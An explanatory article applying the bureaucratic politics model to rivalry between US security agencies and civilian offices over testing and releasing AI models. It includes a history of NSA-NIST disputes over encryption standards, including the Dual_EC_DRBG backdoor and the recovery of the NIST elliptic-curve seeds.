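# Bureaucratic rivalry between security agencies and civilian regulators over AI oversight

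## How agency missions can shape safety rules: the bureaucratic politics model

Bureaucratic rivalry over AI oversight is the competition among government agencies for the power to examine advanced AI models, judge how dangerous they are and act on the result. In the United States, it is mainly between security agencies and civilian agencies. Security agencies are intelligence, military and law-enforcement bodies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Civilian agencies set standards, issue licenses or regulate, though some cannot compel companies to do anything. In December 2026, the two groups were still competing over who should test the most capable models.

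Political scientists often explain such contests with the bureaucratic politics model, the theory that government policy is often a bargain among agencies with different missions rather than one actor's reasoned choice. An agency's mission is the task that its staff believe it exists to perform and that outsiders judge it on. Its turf is the subjects and decisions over which it claims authority. If the theory holds for AI, a government that moves testing from a standards body to an intelligence agency will eventually get different safety rules. But scholars built the theory on nuclear crises and defense budgets and have disputed it since the early 1970s, so applying it to AI requires care.

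### Five powers over a model

Who may judge an AI model dangerous? The answer need not be a single agency, because the authority to evaluate a model consists of five powers that a government can hand out separately:

- Getting access: obtaining the model from the company, early enough and in a form complete enough to test.
- Testing: choosing which hazards to look for, and running the experiments.
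- Setting the danger threshold: deciding how much capability, or how high a chance of harm, is too much.
- Deciding what follows: allowing the release, delaying it, restricting who may use the model, or doing nothing.
- Publishing: telling the company, Congress, other governments or the public what the tests found.

The split matters in practice because an office that only runs tests can find a serious danger that another office then ignores. Officials who set the threshold decide many cases in advance, though they may never work with a model directly. An agency that cannot stop a release can still make it very awkward if it is free to publish its findings.

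### What the agencies answer for

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects American systems. Its officials get credit, mostly out of public view, for obtaining secrets and foreseeing attacks, and they take the blame when an adversary gets into a government network or a sensitive method leaks. If a useful AI product never reached the market, it would not affect their record. FBI officials face similar incentives on crime and terrorism, since Congress holds hearings on the attacks that agents missed. Pentagon commanders fear an enemy with a dangerous model, but they also want the best American models for their own forces, so a long delay at home would hurt them too.

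The three civilian offices that matter most are all in the Commerce Department, whose wider job is to promote American business. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the government's measurement and standards body. It cannot compel companies, so its standards succeed only when engineers trust them enough to adopt them, and suspicion that NIST had secretly acted for another agency would hurt it badly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses. Exporters blame it for slow licenses and lost sales, while security officials blame it for goods that reach an adversary. The Center, the government's AI testing office, was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and has been CAISSI since autumn 2026. Its staff depend on technical credibility and, wherever they have no legal power to demand a model, on companies'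 willingness to hand one over.

These sketches of incentives do not establish how any particular official thinks. The theory is meant to answer whether such incentives determine what agencies do.

### Allison's three explanations of one decision

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and after several days of argument President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) explains that decision three times, each time with a different idea of what a government is. He expanded the article into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971.

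He illustrates the difference with a chess game on a screen, where the viewer sees the pieces move but not who moves them. The viewer would naturally assume a single player with a plan. After several games, though, the viewer might suspect that a loose alliance of organizations is playing, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or that several players with different aims share the pieces and bargain over every move. Bargaining would explain a move by the black rook that loses a knight and gains nothing for the black side, but makes the rook the chief guardian of its corner of the board.

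In Model I, the rational policy model, the analyst treats the government as a single player, identifies its goal, and shows that the act was a sensible way to reach it. On this account, Kennedy chose the blockade because it lay between doing nothing and attacking, left the next choice to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and meant that any clash would happen in the Caribbean, where the American navy was strongest.

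Model II, the organizational process model, treats government as an alliance of organizations, each with its own routines. Leaders can choose only among things that some organization already knows how to do, and the organization will do them its own way. During the Cuban missile crisis, American manuals classed the Soviet missiles as mobile, so planners assumed that destroying them would take extensive bombing. In the second week, a closer look showed that moving the missiles would take six days, which made a limited air strike a realistic option, but by then Kennedy had chosen the blockade. The Navy ran the blockade from its own plan. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the Navy's chief what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo, the admiral waved the Manual of Navy Regulations at him and shouted that it was all in there.

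In Model III, the bureaucratic politics model, officials in particular jobs share power, disagree, and bargain through established channels, and the result may be something that none of them wanted. At first Kennedy and most of his advisers favored an air strike. McNamara argued for the blockade and held to that position. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, likened a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, and the president's counsel Theodore Sorensen sided with him and McNamara. Allison thought it mattered a good deal that the men the president trusted most ended up on the same side, while the strike's backers were mostly people he trusted less.

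Several parts of Model III apply to AI. Officials come to see an issue from the position they hold, which Allison attributes to the selective information that reaches them, whom the organization recruits, how long people stay, pressure from close colleagues, and what the organization rewards. Outside clients and friendly congressional committees strengthen the effect. Allison calls the regular routes by which a type of issue reaches a decision "action-channels." A channel determines in advance who takes part, when they enter, and what advantages they have. An official's power combines formal authority, expertise, outside backing and skill with other people's opinion of all these.

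Graham Allison also observes that an official who admits doubt in a meeting loses to one who sounds sure, so someone who leans 51 to 49 toward one course will argue as if the matter were plain. An agency that announces that a model is safe, or that it is not, may therefore be less certain than it sounds.

Suppose the American government delays the release of an AI model. Analysts using Models I, II and III would ask different questions about the delay, and all three questions can have true answers. An analyst using Model I would ask what danger justified the delay. One using Model II would ask which tests the testing office already had, since an office full of skilled hackers will presumably test for hacking first, even if another harm is more likely. One using Model III would ask who took part in the decision, who had the right to sign it, and whose objection the others could ignore.

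### Essence, seats and autonomy

Allison says less about why agencies care much more about some tasks than others. Morton Halperin explains this in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* with the idea of "organizational essence", the dominant view inside an agency of what its missions and capabilities should be. People in the agency will fight for work that belongs to the essence and can be surprisingly indifferent to the rest. In one of Allison's examples, the Air Force's Tactical Air Command designed its planes and trained its pilots to fight enemy aircraft. Supporting ground troops in limited wars such as Vietnam was the more probable job, but the war did little to change these preparations.

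An agency can have two missions that conflict, as the NSA does with intercepting messages and protecting them, and its public position may depend on which group is dominant. Halperin makes a similar point about whole governments, whose actions may look well planned from abroad but be shaky compromises between rival offices.

The best-known sentence in this literature is "where you stand depends on where you sit", known as Miles's law after Rufus Miles, a federal budget official. In the late 1940s, Miles headed the office that handled labor and welfare spending, and he drew the phrase from events among the employees he supervised there. Allison thought Don K. Price had said it first, and Miles himself admitted that the idea was as old as Plato. The law means that a new person in a job will eventually take roughly the same positions as their predecessor.

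In *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson says an agency has a mission when its people share, and approve of, a view of its central task. The leaders of such an agency value autonomy, meaning a task that is clearly theirs and few rivals or outside constraints on how they do it. They may value it more than growth, so agencies sometimes turn down work. Wilson's example is the FBI, which for years under J. Edgar Hoover avoided narcotics cases, where the risk of corruption was high.

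An agency may not want every power it could get. A measurement office, for example, might well want to test AI models without wanting the power to block them, because blocking would bring lawsuits, angry companies and close political supervision. If its leaders said that another agency should make the final decision, they could be protecting their autonomy, and an observer who expects every agency to seek more power would misread their motives.

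### A threshold example

A simple calculation shows how agencies' missions could shape safety rules even when everyone acts in good faith. An agency has to decide whether to block the release of a model, which its testers estimate will cause serious harm with probability p. The agency could make the mistake of blocking a harmless model, which causes a loss B, or of releasing a dangerous one, which causes a loss M.

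If the agency releases the model, the expected cost is p × M. If it blocks, the expected cost is (1 − p) × B, because blocking is a mistake only when the model was harmless. Blocking is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

p > B / (B + M)

The right-hand side is the agency's danger threshold. Suppose officials at one agency rate the severity of a wrong block at 1 and of a missed danger at 9, while officials at another rate them at 2 and 3. Both agencies receive the same test report, which gives a 25 percent chance of harm.

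| | Costs of 1 and 9 | Costs of 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold | 1 / (1 + 9) = 10% | 2 / (2 + 3) = 40% |
| Expected cost of releasing | 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 |
| Expected cost of blocking | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.75 × 2 = 1.50 |
| Decision | Block | Release |

Each agency has decided correctly by its own standards. They would also disagree about any other model whose estimated chance of harm is between 10 and 40 percent, and further testing would end the disagreement only if it moved the estimate outside that range. Each agency's threshold depends only on how serious it considers one mistake relative to the other, so rating both mistakes ten times as serious would not change it.

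An agency's behavior is shaped by the consequences it bears itself. Wrongly blocking a model hurts the company and the patients, programmers or students who would have used it, but may never affect an intelligence official. An office that nobody holds responsible for missed dangers will likewise be little affected by the harm they do to the public. Society's threshold, which would count the harm to everyone, could be below 10 percent, above 40, or in between.

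The security agency is probably often the more cautious one, but the formula doesn't require it to be. Pentagon officials who badly want a model for their own forces would put a lot of weight on the harm from a delay. Security officials might also choose an option missing from the example, keeping a model from the public while their own people go on using it. Real decisions include such middle options, which reduce the conflict between blocking and releasing a model but don't remove it.

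*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond 1992) draws a general distinction between officials who disagree because they have different goals and those who share a goal but hold different beliefs about how to reach it. Both kinds of disagreement can be bitter, and they look alike from outside. For example, two agencies with the same 40 percent threshold would also split over a model if one agency's testers put the chance of harm at 25 percent and the other's put it at 50. Better evidence could bring these two agencies together, whereas the agencies in the table would agree only if the evidence moved the estimate out of the band. Telling the cases apart requires knowing both the estimate and the threshold, which agencies seldom state separately.

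### Four predictions

The theory becomes useful once it makes predictions that could turn out to be false. Four such predictions about contests over technical oversight follow fairly directly from it.

1. Positions follow missions. The stand an agency takes should match what it answers for, and should stay much the same when its head or the president changes.
2. Agencies fight over who leads, who must be consulted and who signs. These disputes should be as hard as the disputes over substance, and should often come before them.
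3. Agencies that lose formal authority keep influence, through expertise, classified information, staff on loan, or a seat on a committee.
4. Agencies that work in secret publish less than agencies whose work depends on public trust, even about the same kind of test.

Miles's law links position to mission, and Allison was most confident of it for budgets and weapons purchases. He illustrates it with a dispute over the B-36 bomber, in which an admiral told Congress that the plane was "a bad gamble with national security", while the civilian head of the Air Force praised its power to destroy distant targets that armies might need years to reach. Neither statement surprised anyone. The prediction about leading and signing comes from Allison's concept of action-channels, because whoever designs a channel partly decides in advance the outcome of the cases that pass through it.

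Allison's strongest evidence that the losers of a policy dispute still influence the outcome again comes from the blockade. Kennedy ordered the Navy, over its protest, to draw its line of ships closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to think. Histories of the crisis record that the president got his way. Allison concluded that the line had probably stayed where the Navy first put it, based on when and where the first ship was boarded and on the destroyer that had trailed it through the night. He admits that part of this is speculation. If he was right, the Navy did not carry out a direct order from a president who was giving the matter his full attention.

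Of the four predictions, the one about publishing is the most loosely tied to the model. It extends the idea of organizational essence, and Allison did not make it. Officials who protect secret sources have good reasons to say little, so silence alone would not prove that they were guarding turf. A better test would compare what a security agency and a civilian agency each published about similar technical findings, and check whether the security agency published a larger share when it stood to gain from publicity.

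### Does the president decide anyway?

Stephen Krasner argued in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that the bureaucratic politics model is misleading and politically dangerous. He thought it hid the power of the president, who picks the heads of agencies, decides whose advice to hear, moves tasks between offices and shapes budgets. In his view, agency heads who disagree with the president for long enough lose their jobs. He also thought the model endangered democracy, because voters can punish leaders for bad choices but have no reason to punish them for decisions the bureaucracy forced on them, and leaders will gladly blame the bureaucracy for failures.

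Krasner uses the missile crisis to make his case. Allison had stressed the timing of the missiles' discovery, and in his book he attributed a ten-day delay before the decisive spy flight to a quarrel between the Central Intelligence Agency and the Air Force over who would fly it. Krasner points out that an attempt on the fifth day failed because the aircraft's engine flamed out, and that bad weather followed, so the quarrel accounts for five days at most. He argues that the larger choices, to reject diplomacy and to begin with a blockade, came from Kennedy's own values.

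Yet Krasner concedes that agencies can make policy by themselves when the president is not paying attention. He also finds Allison more convincing on how agencies carry out decisions than on how presidents reach them, and calls the pages on the Navy's blockade the most chilling in the book. Wilfrid Kohl later compared several models of policy making under President Richard Nixon in *The Nixon-Kissinger Foreign Policy System and U.S.-European Relations*. According to Bendor and Hammond's summary, Kohl found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when Nixon and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference about it.

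*Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process* (Paul Hoyt, 2000) would apply the model only where a group makes the decision, no single member can settle it alone, and the members disagree. The Cuban missile crisis, the most famous case in the literature, fails this test because Kennedy stayed away from much of the group's discussion and then announced what he had decided. Hoyt treats this as a reason to look for better cases rather than to reject the theory.

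Some decisions about AI testing meet his conditions better than others. While the White House is busy with other matters, officials can settle among themselves which hazards to test for, how to word an agreement with a company, whom to consult and how much to publish. But a president is likely to want to decide whether to block a famous company's newest model. Agency missions therefore probably influence the routine parts of evaluation authority more clearly than the decisions that make the news.

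Even an attentive president depends on what the agencies report. Bendor and Hammond find two reasons in the older literature why a president might bargain with subordinates he can dismiss: they may have allies in Congress or elsewhere outside the executive branch, and they may know things he does not. Bendor and Hammond add that a president who recognizes his own ignorance can correct for it by consulting widely. That may be hard with AI, because if only one agency has tested a model and its results are secret, the president has nobody else to ask. This problem is the starting point of the argument for overlapping agencies, and it suggests that the power to test models is worth having even without the power to decide.

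### Do officials stand where they sit?

Miles's law has held up less well than the rest of the theory. By position, the secretary of defense should have been the hawk in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but McNamara began by arguing that the missiles made little strategic difference. Krasner adds that in the Vietnam debates of 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defense pressed for diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military's prerogatives. Some of the most important people in the Cuban discussions represented no agency. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen answered to the president, and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson held no office. The military chiefs did urge force, as the law predicts.

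Robert Art made a related objection in 1973, which Bendor and Hammond take up. Senior officials often share a view of the world, which can matter more than their separate jobs. Once the principal advisers believed that nothing less than force would work in Korea and the Dominican Republic, they supported it unanimously. Only one or two questioned using force over Cuba and Vietnam. When officials agree, they have little to bargain about. Something similar could happen with AI if officials in every agency came to see the whole subject as a race with China. Their missions would still differ, but most of the arguments over release might disappear.

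Hoyt reports that more rigorous studies failed to find the link between officials' positions and their stands that the strict form of the law predicts. Defenders reply that hardly anyone ever held the strict form. Allison always allowed that personality and conviction filter the effect of the job, and the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*, which he wrote with Philip Zelikow, holds only that position "strongly influenced" a person's stand. This weaker claim is believable but much harder to refute.

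A fair test of the model should probably look below the cabinet. A secretary of defense has made a career elsewhere and owes the job to the president. The staff who draft an agency's formal comments on technical standards year after year have been subject to the influences Allison lists, such as recruitment, colleagues and rewards. If an agency's mission shapes its positions anywhere, it should do so in those comments.

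### A theory that can absorb anything

Bendor and Hammond object that Model III has so many variables, including position, personality, skill, reputation, friendships and confusion, that hardly any outcome could count against it. They call it an "analytical kitchen sink". They also argue that many of its propositions do not follow from its assumptions, so a successful prediction reveals little about the theory. They think Allison and Halperin (1972) were probably mistaken to merge Model II with Model III in *Bureaucratic Politics* before anyone had worked out what each model assumed.

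This criticism is hard to answer, except by using the theory to explain less. The four predictions above deliberately leave out personality and confusion. They will miss much of what happened in any real dispute, but a reader can at least check them against the record.

The same two critics find it strange that a theory about politics inside a hierarchy includes so little about the hierarchy itself. They cite Warner Schilling's older study of the 1950 defense budget. Reformers had proposed replacing the separate services with commands for all-out war, limited war and continental defense, partly to end the rivalry between the services. Schilling argued that the quarrels would continue in different places. The dispute between the Air Force and the Navy over whether to launch nuclear weapons from land or sea would become a private one inside the all-out war command. The Air Force's internal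 dispute over strategic and tactical planes would become a public one between two commands. Different people would then settle each question, perhaps with different results.

The location of an AI testing office within government can change policy outcomes even if no official changes their mind, because it affects who settles disputes. When the office is in the Commerce Department, a clash between testers and export licensers can be settled by the commerce secretary, who is also responsible for supporting American business. If the office were in an intelligence agency, the testers' disagreements with their colleagues would stay inside that agency, but any disagreement with Commerce would be a dispute between departments that only the White House could resolve.

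### Rival explanations

An agency's position may fit its mission but have another cause. Kohl judged that explaining American foreign policy under Nixon required at least six models, singly or in combination, and disputes over AI are unlikely to be simpler to explain. Four alternative explanations are worth checking in every case.

Krasner would look first to presidential choice to explain the agencies' positions. Amos Perlmutter agrees in *The Presidential Political Center and Foreign Policy*, arguing that a political center around the president has dominated security policy since 1945. Timing can help distinguish the president's influence from that of an agency's mission. If several agencies with different missions change their positions together soon after an election or a White House order, the president is the better explanation. If an agency keeps pressing its old position by quieter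 means after the order, its mission probably has some independent influence.

Industry pressure is harder to separate from an agency's own interests, because Allison already counts outside clients among the influences that narrow an agency's view. An agency that licenses exports hears from exporters every day, and after some years the exporters' interests and its own may be difficult to tell apart. The informative cases are those in which a company asks for something that would reduce the agency's authority, and officials have to choose between the company's interests and the agency's.

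People also carry loyalties from job to job. A small group who worked together in one administration, or who share a strong view about AI, may end up in three agencies and push the same policy in all of them. Tracking individuals can reveal this. If an official moves from a civilian office to a security agency and keeps making the same arguments, the faction explains the official's position better than the agency does. If the official's views shift within a year or so, that supports Miles's law.

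The last alternative is that the threat really changed. In the threshold example, a new experiment that raised the estimated chance of harm from 25 to 50 percent would lead both agencies to block the model, with no change in either one's mission. A real change in the threat should move agencies with different missions in the same direction at about the same time, and leave evidence such as a test result or an attack. A security agency that announces a new danger and claims new authority in the same week may be right about the danger, but if the evidence is classified, outsiders cannot tell.

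## The NSA and NIST: who sets civilian encryption standards, 1984 to 2026

Classified evidence caused the same trouble in an older dispute over who should write the American government's encryption standards. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. NIST, known until 1988 as the National Bureau of Standards, has published these standards since 1977. The NSA knew far more about encryption, but much of its work was reading foreigners' encrypted messages. NIST's best advice therefore came from an agency with a motive to keep some encryption weak.

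The standards bind only federal agencies, but they also influence what private buyers use. *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, which the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote for Congress in 1994, explains that federal agencies buy so much equipment that a federal standard gives manufacturers a large and stable market. Manufacturers build to the standard, and private buyers choose from what is on sale. By 1993, 40 manufacturers were making validated products for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the first federal encryption standard.

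### Reagan's directive and the law against it

Commerce and the NSA were already fighting over jurisdiction in the 1970s. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter put the Defense Department in charge of protecting information that bore on national security. He made Commerce responsible for protecting the government's other unclassified information and for helping companies protect theirs. *Stopping Science* (Banisar, 1999) recounts how the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, lobbied to end Commerce's role until the department's office lost most of its funding in 1982 and closed. Banisar was a privacy lawyer and a harsh critic of the NSA, but he draws on many of the agencies' own documents.

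In September 1984 President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which dealt with government computer systems holding sensitive but unclassified information. It made the secretary of defense responsible for the security of these systems and the NSA's director "national manager" for the work. The NSA could now examine civilian agencies' systems for weaknesses and approve or reject every standard, technique and piece of equipment for securing them.

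Clinton Brooks, a senior NSA official, wrote in a 1992 internal memorandum that the NSA had "engineered" the directive through the Reagan administration and so removed the Bureau of Standards from the field. EPIC, an advocacy group, obtained the memorandum under the Freedom of Information Act and quotes the passage on its page *Computer Security Act of 1987*. Officials do exaggerate their agency's old victories, and Krasner would point to the president's signature, but the memorandum suggests that the president approved a plan the NSA had written.

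In October 1986 the national security adviser, Admiral John Poindexter, widened the definition of sensitive information to include economic, financial, agricultural and many other government interests. Raymond Kammer, the Bureau's deputy director, told Congress that the new definition covered any data that anyone would spend money on. According to Banisar, NSA and CIA officials used the two directives to justify visits to private database companies, and one of them, the owner of LEXIS/NEXIS, eventually removed the technical reports it had obtained from a government service.

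Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988. The Act gave the Bureau, soon renamed NIST, final authority over standards for sensitive unclassified information in federal systems, while the NSA kept authority over classified systems. NIST could draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only as far as it judged them suitable for civilian agencies.

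While the bill was in committee, some participants proposed letting the NSA write technical guidelines that the Bureau would have to use. The House Government Operations Committee refused, reasoning that nearly all the research was technical, so the Bureau would have been left with little more than physical security and administrative procedures. The committee also argued that the Pentagon's mission gave it a natural tendency to restrict information, so it could hardly balance secrecy and free exchange objectively.

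### How the 1989 memorandum worked

In March 1989, about fourteen months after the Act became law, the two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding on how to carry it out. Kammer, by then acting director, signed for NIST, and Vice Admiral William Studeman signed for the NSA. Schneier (1996) reprints the full text in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*.

The memorandum set up a Technical Working Group of six federal employees, three each from NIST and the NSA, with people from other agencies joining as needed. The group had to review any security technique NIST planned to develop for sensitive systems for consistency with national security before NIST disclosed it publicly. NIST also agreed to ask the NSA for help on all matters related to cryptographic algorithms.

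Each agency had three members, and there was no voting rule or casting vote, so neither could outvote the other. If they failed to agree within 60 days, either could take the matter to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and it might then go through the National Security Council to the president. Nobody could act on the issue until it was settled.

That last provision gave the NSA most of its power. Because the group was reviewing NIST's proposals, a deadlock stopped them from moving forward, which was usually what the NSA wanted. To overcome an objection, NIST had to persuade a commerce secretary who didn't understand the algorithm to argue over it with a defense secretary who didn't understand it either, perhaps in front of the president.

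| | Under the 1987 Act | Under the 1989 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| When an objection arises | After Commerce issues a standard | Before the public hears of a technique |
| Who settles it | The president, who cannot delegate the decision | The working group, then the two secretaries, then possibly the president |
| Notice | To two congressional committees and in the *Federal Register* | None required |
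| Meanwhile | The standard stands | No action |

Milton Socolar of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, told a House subcommittee in 1989 that NIST seemed to have granted the NSA more than the advisory role in the Act (*National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*). NIST replied that the group would review only research projects, not finished standards. Socolar was not reassured, because the NSA could still delay a project that NIST wanted.

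The NSA had a serious argument for early review. Brooks told OTA that if the agency waited for NIST to announce a proposed standard, the technology would already be public. Nobody can make a published algorithm secret again, so an appeal to the president under the Act would come too late to prevent the harm. That would justify some private consultation, but it less clearly justifies an indefinite halt whenever the two agencies disagreed.

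Senior staff at both agencies also pointed out that nobody had ever used the Act's appeal procedure, which they took as evidence of a good working relationship. This is weak evidence, because NIST could have been giving in before disputes reached an appeal.

### Thirty-five people

NIST was in a poor position to resist. OTA published the figures for its computer-security work, in millions of dollars:

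| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Paid by other agencies | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 17 |
| 1989 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 33 |
| 1991 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 37 |
| 1993 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 35 |

The Act roughly doubled the staff of the NIST office that was supposed to be a civilian counterweight to the NSA, but growth then mostly stopped. By 1993 other agencies, mainly the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, were paying about 35 percent of the office's budget.

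The NSA's budget and headcount were secret, so the auditors could not list them beside NIST's. In August 2013 the *Washington Post* published a leaked budget that gave the agency $10.8 billion for that year. Most of this paid for interception, so it is not a fair measure of the NSA's work on standards, but NIST's entire computer-security program had run on about $6 million twenty years earlier. The NSA also employed a large staff of mathematicians who could attack a proposed algorithm with methods that no university researcher had yet discovered. NIST officials often had no independent way to check their warnings.

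### The Digital Signature Standard, 1991 to 1994

A digital signature is a number attached to an electronic document to show who sent it and that nobody has altered it since. The Bureau of Standards asked for suitable methods in June 1982, then dropped the project at the NSA's request, according to a GAO investigation that OTA cites.

NIST tried again in 1989, through the new working group. Its members preferred RSA, which companies already used widely. RSA can sign documents, encrypt them, and deliver the secret keys for other kinds of encryption. The NSA wanted a standard that could only sign, probably because a federal standard that included strong encryption would have spread it to the people whose messages the NSA collected.

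Minutes from January 1990 record that the NIST members were finding it "difficult, if not impossible" to reconcile the concerns of the NSA, NIST and the public. In October an NSA memorandum described a plan to present the agency's proposal to Kammer and to consider "escalating the problem" if he refused. Kammer accepted it in April 1991. The NSA had provided the algorithm and decided to leave encryption out.

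NIST announced the proposed standard that August. The public learned how large the NSA's role had been only after Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an association of computing specialists, sued for the documents. More than a hundred companies, trade associations and individuals sent comments, nearly all of them hostile. They objected that:

- the standard could not keep a message private;
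- it was incompatible with RSA, which much of the industry had adopted;
- an intelligence agency had designed it in secret;
- its 512-bit modulus, the large number on which the security of a signature rests, was too small.

Some critics also feared a trapdoor, because whoever chose the system's prime numbers might deliberately choose weak ones. According to an NSA reply in the PRIVACY Forum archive, the agency preferred trusted central offices but had modified the design when NIST asked for something more decentralized. The final standard included a procedure for generating the primes that outsiders could check. NIST and the NSA also raised the maximum modulus to 1,024 bits. Commerce issued the standard, which still did not include encryption, in May 1994, almost twelve years after the first request.

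NIST passed over RSA partly because of national security, but also because the method was patented and NIST wanted a standard that anyone could use without paying royalties. NSA officials told OTA that the released minutes were misleading, because managers at the two agencies had agreed throughout. That may be true, and it fits the earlier suggestion that an agency's mission shows most clearly below its top management. NIST's technical staff argued for the method that its users wanted, but its acting director, who had to keep working with the NSA, compromised.

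OTA concluded that the signature standard was part of a long-term strategy to slow the spread of encryption that the government could not break. The strategy also included export limits on encryption and the Clipper chip, a key-escrow device.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption needs random numbers, because an attacker who can predict a key can read whatever it encrypts. Most computers start with a short random secret and use a fixed calculation to stretch it into a long stream of numbers that look random. In 2006 NIST approved four ways to do this. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was far slower than the others.

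The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that satisfy an equation and that a computer can add together. Adding a point Q to itself s times gives a new point, written sQ. This is easy to calculate, but with a large curve nobody knows a practical way to work backward from Q and sQ to s. The standard specified two fixed points, P and Q. In outline, the generator holds a secret number s and repeats these steps:

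1. Calculate sQ and output most of its x-coordinate as the next "random" number.
2. Calculate sP and use its x-coordinate as the new secret number.

An eavesdropper who sees an output can recover sQ by trying the 65,536 possible values of the 16 bits that the generator drops. That should be useless without s. But suppose that the person who chose the points had picked a number d and arranged that P = dQ. Then that person could multiply the recovered point by d:

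d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. Anyone who knows d can use that number to predict all later output, including any encryption keys made from it. Someone who doesn't know d sees an ordinary generator and cannot tell from P and Q whether anyone else knows it, so it mattered that the standard did not explain where Q came from.

In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, gave a short talk at the CRYPTO conference about a possible back door in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard. They showed that someone who knew a secret number relating two of the generator's constants could predict its future output after seeing about 32 bytes. They did not accuse the NSA of having that number. NIST did not advise against using the generator until 2013, and it left the generator in the published standard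 until 2015.

NIST had been warned before publication. In October 2004 one of its cryptographers, John Kelsey, asked an outside colleague on the project, Don Johnson, where Q came from. Johnson replied, in an email that NIST later released, that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea of generating it in a checkable way, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. NIST would probably have stopped there if it had had more confidence in its own judgment.

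In September 2013 newspapers reported on NSA documents about encryption that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The *Guardian* described "covert measures to ensure NSA control over setting of international encryption standards". The *New York Times* connected the documents to the 2006 standard and quoted an NSA memorandum in which the agency boasted that it had become the standard's "sole editor". In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of the company's products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened anything.

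Cook (2026) treats the backdoor as established fact in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. Nobody outside the NSA has produced d for the published points, which would be the final proof. But the generator's structure, the 2004 email and the 2013 documents all support the existence of a backdoor, and no innocent explanation accounts for them nearly as well. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's former research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop its support for the generator after the 2007 talk was regrettable, but he did not admit to a backdoor.

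The design was also dangerous because an intruder could take over any back door it contained. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, disclosed that intruders had altered the software in its firewalls. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues found that the intruders had replaced Juniper's version of Q with their own.

NIST advised against using the generator within days of the 2013 reports. It removed the generator from a draft of the standard in April 2014 and completed the revision in 2015. It also asked its outside advisory committee for a review. In a July 2014 report, the committee's expert panel, which included RSA co-inventor Ronald Rivest, urged NIST to hire more cryptographers and rely less on the NSA. The panel said NIST could still ask for the NSA's advice but needed to be able to assess and reject it. In 2016 NIST adopted written rules for developing cryptographic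 standards, based on openness and public review. The law changed little. Under the current statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §278g–3*, NIST still has the mission of developing the standards and must still consult the NSA.

### The seeds of the elliptic curves

The NSA had supplied another set of unexplained numbers some years earlier. In 2000 NIST published a list of elliptic curves for digital signatures, and one of them, P-256, is now among the most widely used. Each curve came with a "seed", an arbitrary string of 160 bits. Software runs the seed through a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable number, and uses the result to set a coefficient in the curve's equation. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA provided the seeds without explanation, and people wondered for decades whether it had chosen them to produce weak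 curves.

The hash gave some protection that Dual_EC_DRBG had lacked. Because nobody could work backward from a weak curve to a seed, a dishonest designer would have had to try seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only the designer knew about. If one curve in a trillion had the weakness, that would take about a trillion attempts. The suspicion therefore depended on how many seeds the NSA could have tried.

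The best available account of the seeds came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician behind the curves, who died in 2023. He recalled that they were hashes of a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", with a counter attached. Neither he nor the colleague who wrote the code could remember the exact words, and people searched for the phrase without success.

On October 16, 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal version of its Claude model had found, in under half an hour, how the NSA actually generated the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves, which showed that the earlier story was wrong. The NSA had used drand48, an ordinary random number generator that comes with many operating systems, and had started it from the computer's clock. The seed for P-256 was the 1,842nd candidate from a generator started at 01:52:34 Universal Time on August 16, 1997. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography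 engineer, had organized a reward for the answer three years before the announcement. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes a separate program he wrote that reproduced the result.

This leaves a dishonest designer very little room to cheat. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and Valsorda also allows for a free choice among the first 16 suitable candidates after each starting time, which makes about a billion (2^30) possibilities. The most worrying attack anyone had proposed, by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, needed a choice among 2^70, roughly a trillion times as many. A weakness common enough to find in a billion attempts would have had to go unnoticed through more than 25 years of public research.

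The method produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published. Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing half, though a bug in software from 1997 is one possibility. The discrepancy does not revive the old suspicion, because the allowance for 16 candidates already covers it.

### What secrecy cost

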